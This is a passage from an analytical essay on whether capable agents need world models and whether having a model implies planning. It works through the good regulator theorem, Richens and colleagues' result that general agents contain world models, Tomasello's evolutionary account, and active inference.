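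An agent with unlimited computing power could instantly compare all 300 combinations again, so it wouldn't need to settle the date to save work. Bratman's argument therefore applies to agents with realistic limits. Even these agents have alternatives to plans. A group that always meets on Tuesdays can coordinate by habit, and the July rule also saves the station from thinking about fuel all year. Settled plans are most valuable when the arrangements are new and one choice affects several others.

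According to Stanford News (2018), Bratman also holds that fitting plans together in a coherent and stable way is part of having unified thinking about what one is doing, and that the norms behind this are essential to people's sense of freedom and autonomy. Even if he's right, this is about what people need to govern their own lives, and an agent could reach its goals for decades without governing itself in that sense.

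### Whether good control requires a model

Planning requires a model, but Richard Kennaway argued in *Without models* that an agent can succeed without one. If he is right, we cannot show that successful agents can plan by first showing that they must have models. He defined a model as mathematics whose quantities and relationships correspond to those of the thing it describes. He argued that, by this definition, a thermostat controls a room's temperature without modelling the room. He also described a simulated walking robot that keeps its balance when a simulated wind or hand pushes it, although nothing in its control program represents either.

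A commenter replied that the thermostat has a model by Kennaway's own definition, because its thermometer reading corresponds to the room's temperature. But by that reasoning, almost every controller has a model. A reading of 18°C represents the room's current temperature but doesn't predict how warm the room would be after an hour of heating. If a model has to predict the results of actions, Kennaway is right that the thermostat has none.

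A useful model can still be very small. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. In the house example, the heating rate of 2°C an hour was enough to calculate that the heating should start at 14:00, which the thermostat alone couldn't do. Kennaway's examples therefore show that an agent can keep its balance or hold a temperature without a model, but not that it can meet every kind of goal without one.

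Kennaway drew on perceptual control theory, whose defenders could treat a long-term goal as the target of a high-level loop that sets targets for lower ones. That explains how an agent can pursue a distant goal steadily, but not how it rejects a bad course of action before trying it. To explain that, William Powers, who founded the theory, had to add imagination to it, as Gulz's account of planning made clear.

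Conant and Ashby reached the opposite conclusion to Kennaway's. In their theorem, the system is in a state S, the regulator makes a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state in the same way, so that

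R = h(S)

for some function h. Since its responses follow the states of the system through h, they called the regulator a model of the system.

An example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot, each a third of the time. In mild and hot weather, the regulator chooses a setting that makes the room comfortable. In cold weather, it tosses a coin to choose between a comfortable setting and a chilly one. The room is then comfortable five-sixths of the time, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the comfortable setting, the entropy would be zero. Whenever a regulator mixes responses that lead to different outcomes from the same state, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. If the responses lead to the same outcome, a simpler regulator can drop the coin toss.

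The proof assumes that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly and that the state and the response fully determine the outcome. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to outcomes that also depend on chance. The main criticism is of what the theorem counts as a model. Alfred Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that h may give the same response to every state. If one setting keeps the room comfortable in all weather, a regulator that never changes its setting is optimal and counts as a model of the weather, even though its response doesn't depend on the weather.

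Harwood also repeats an example of a thermostat that almost always heats a room to 350°F. Nobody would want this thermostat, but it does well by Conant and Ashby's standard because its outcome has very low entropy. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls their main theorem correct but trivial. Conant and Ashby accepted that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered those needlessly complex. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a good controller must predict anything.

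In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth found conditions under which a regulator has to store something closer to a real model. The regulator receives information first and learns only later which decision it faces. It must make the best possible decision while storing as little information as it can. The possible decisions must also vary enough that any difference in the probabilities would change at least one of them.

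Suppose someone reads a weather report in the morning and may keep only a short note. In the evening they can buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains the next day. If the ticket always costs 50p, the note only has to record whether rain is more likely than not. But if the ticket could have any price, the note has to distinguish a 70% chance of rain from a 75% chance, because at 72p the ticket is worth buying only if the chance is 75%. The shortest note that always leads to the best decision is then the probability of rain.

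An agent with long-term goals is often in a similar position, since it gathers information before it knows what the information will be for. But real agents rarely make perfect decisions or store as little information as possible. And although these probabilities describe the state of the world, the agent could still look up its response to them in a table. Wentworth's result gives a reason to expect a capable agent to have beliefs, but it doesn't show that the agent compares courses of action.

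Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a more general theorem by giving the observer a larger role. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, the agent and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states forever. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that may accompany it while the two remain within that set, and treat the list as what the agent believes to be possible. They prove that these beliefs always change consistently with what the agent senses, at least in deterministic systems that change in steps.

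But the beliefs may be trivial. The theorem covers a detective who interviews witnesses, eliminates suspects and changes beliefs with the evidence, but it also covers a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so an observer who interprets it this way has to say that it always believes the same thing. Conant and Ashby concluded that a designer should always begin by making a model. Virgo and colleagues reject this advice because a designer can make a regulator as simple as a doorstop without one.

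### What success at many goals implies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger result for agents that can pursue many different goals. It tests whether an agent could in principle be intelligent without learning a model of the world, as Brooks had suggested.

They assume a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent can always get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. Given a goal, it acts without randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

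Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that someone who gives the agent goals and watches its choices can estimate P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method gives the agent a series of bets. Suppose pushing a sticky door opens it 70% of the time. We tell the agent to press either a blue button or a red one, and then push the door 100 times. It succeeds if it pressed blue and the door opens at most r times, or if it pressed red and the door opens more than r times. A good agent presses red when r is 60 and blue when r is 80. It switches near 70, and from this we can infer the probability that the door opens.

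The estimate improves with longer goals. Suppose the agent's chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible. Under the formula, the estimate for the sticky door could be off by up to 68 percentage points if goals have only two subgoals, which makes it almost useless. The maximum error falls to about 7 points with 101 subgoals and about 0.7 points with 10,001.

Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents they trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks an assumption of the theorem. The estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

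The result doesn't apply to agents that only pursue goals for the next step. If an agent just has to open the door now, it needs to know that pushing works better than pulling, but not how often pushing works. It would push whether the door opened 70% of the time or 95%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent can't be used to usefully narrow down the probabilities, even if it always chooses the best action.

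In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the full state. These agents have to do more than half as well as the best possible agent, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons would always do at least half as well as the best, and no one could learn anything about the door from its choices. Cifuentes also showed that an agent that doesn't act randomly needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed, since goals with a choice between just two sequences are enough.

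Under these assumptions, an agent must have information about the world. However much memory it has, it can't succeed at all these goals unless its choices reflect what its actions do. But the theorem applies to agents with many possible goals, and an agent can have just one long-term goal. The station's July rule, for example, serves a single goal for ten years. The theorem also doesn't require accurate information about rare events, because an agent can often succeed without it.

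The theorem also doesn't show whether such an agent needs feedback, because the original version assumes that the agent sees the full state at every step.

### Why a model does not imply a planner

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that an agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. For example, an agent might look up its actions in a table that gives the best action for every goal and every history. The method for estimating probabilities would still work on this agent, because it needs only the agent's choices. The table contains the door's 70% in the sense that its entries change from red to blue when r is near 70. But an agent that reads one entry doesn't predict what the door will do or compare the two buttons.

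The proof by Cifuentes contains an even clearer example. An agent that can't see the full state can choose the right button and then move at random until it has pushed the door 100 times. Because the goals have no time limit, this strategy is as good as any other. The agent may even reach its goal without detecting it. Its first choice reveals how often the door opens, yet the agent never plans a route to the door. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might not hold if the agent also had to be quick.

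To show that an agent plans with its model, researchers have to find out how it makes its choices. In the Sokoban experiments, they changed the routes that a network represented and found that its moves changed too.

The theorem can still support an argument for planning if we add realistic limits. Even in a world of 20 states, an agent that has to visit ten states in a given order could receive about ten trillion different goals. A table with an entry for each goal would be impractical, whereas an agent with a model could work out what to do once it received its goal. This is a good reason to expect versatile agents to plan, but it isn't a proof, because an agent might also learn shortcuts that work for many goals, as the chess networks learned to choose strong moves without explicit search.

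### Feedback first, planning later

In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), the psychologist Michael Tomasello argues for both feedback control and planning based on how they evolved. He starts from the fact that nature can't prepare an organism for every situation it may meet. Some organisms therefore work as feedback control systems, which pursue goals, decide how to act in the present situation, and monitor the result. This argument resembles Ginsberg's objection to storing a response for every situation, but by itself it supports feedback, not planning.

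Tomasello (2024), in *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, proposes that planning evolved after feedback control. In his account, the first vertebrates, for which he uses today's lizards as a model, had a simple feedback control system and could only decide whether or not to act. The first mammals, for which he uses squirrels, added a second level that can imagine several possible actions and choose one before acting. The first great apes added a third level that monitors this thinking and can reconsider a decision. Each level supervises the one below, so the feedback system remains in use.

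Tomasello sees a similar order in children. At eight months, a baby can find a toy under a cloth. But if an adult hides the toy under cloth A several times and then under cloth B while the baby watches, the baby often still looks under A. Babies also reach straight for a toy behind a transparent barrier and hit the barrier, even after failing several times. Both mistakes become rare at around 11 months. Tomasello proposes that younger babies respond to one attractive action at a time, while older ones can compare one action with another.

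The baby at the barrier behaves much like the agent on the grid that got stuck at the wall because it only reduced its distance to the goal. But a baby might make this mistake even if it can imagine reaching round the glass, because it can't stop itself from reaching straight ahead. Tomasello accepts that self-restraint is part of the explanation, and argues that choosing between actions always involves holding one of them back. The experiments fit his account, but they don't show directly that the younger babies imagine only one action.

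In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), Tomasello suggests that people who want to make AI more human-like could learn from this series of increasingly complex designs. His advice concerns what agents need in practice, but engineers don't have to build each new agent out of an earlier one, as evolution did. Many robots now run on networks that could already process language and images before anyone trained them to control an arm. Planning may also have evolved more than once. Tomasello follows only the line that led to humans, so his account doesn't explain the behaviour of ravens and jays.

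His account better supports the claim that the two mechanisms do different jobs. A squirrel that has chosen between two branches still has to correct its balance as it jumps, and better balance wouldn't help it work out which branch leads to food.

### One process or two?

Some researchers doubt that feedback and planning are separate mechanisms. In *Navigating the Affordance Landscape*, Giovanni Pezzulo and Paul Cisek (2016) extend feedback control from movement to thought. They describe behaviour as a competition among affordances, the opportunities for action in a situation, such as climbing a branch or grasping a fruit. The competition happens at several levels at once, from particular movements to more abstract goals.

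An animal chooses among affordances partly by predicting each action's immediate result and the new affordances the action would create. Suppose a monkey can't reach a fruit but can push a box beneath it. Pushing the box brings no food, but it gives the monkey something to climb, and climbing brings the fruit within reach. By creating affordances it can use later, an animal can work towards a distant goal.

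Planning could plausibly develop from the control of movement in this way, without a separate planning system, but the two would still differ. The monkey is planning if it compares pushing the box with jumping by predicting where each would lead, whichever part of its brain makes the predictions. It is not planning if it pushes boxes only because doing so has led to food before.

Active inference also describes feedback control and planning with one set of ideas. In this theory, an agent acts to make its observations match the ones its model of the world leads it to expect or prefer. Some of its proponents divide behaviour into three kinds. A reactive agent, such as a thermostat, responds without predicting the results of its actions. A "sentient" agent chooses by predicting what it would observe after each action. An intentional agent also aims for a particular end state, and works backwards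 from it to rule out actions that don't lead there. These proponents suggest that insects might be sentient in this sense and mammals intentional.

The name "sentient" is misleading because this definition doesn't require the agent to feel anything. Its proponents applied it to cultures of nerve cells that had learned to play the video game Pong. Their simulations suggested that the cells' behaviour could be sentient but not intentional. They also tested simulated intentional agents on grids and on the Tower of Hanoi, where working backwards from the goal helped the agents find solutions quickly. However, this method requires a precise goal and accurate knowledge of what each action does, which agents with long-term goals often lack.

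Both "sentient" and intentional agents plan if they compare several courses of action, so active inference still distinguishes feedback from planning, but it draws the line in a different place. Its proponents also class model-free reward learning as reactive, but some agents that learn from rewards use models to simulate possible futures before they act. The label for an agent's design matters less than whether the agent compares courses of action.

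Working backwards from the goal can also produce a plan that feedback control can use. On the earlier grid, a planner can give the goal square the number 0, every square one move away the number 1, and so on. The start gets 10, and the square in front of the wall, where the simple rule got stuck, gets 9. The squares above and below it get 8. An agent in front of the wall can now go up or down, because either move lowers its number, and it will reach the goal if it lowers the number at every step.

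Calculating these numbers is planning, because it requires a model and covers many squares that the agent may never visit. Following them is feedback, because the agent measures its position, reads the number there, and acts to reduce it. If someone extends the wall, the numbers may go out of date, as any stored policy can, and the planner then has to recalculate them.
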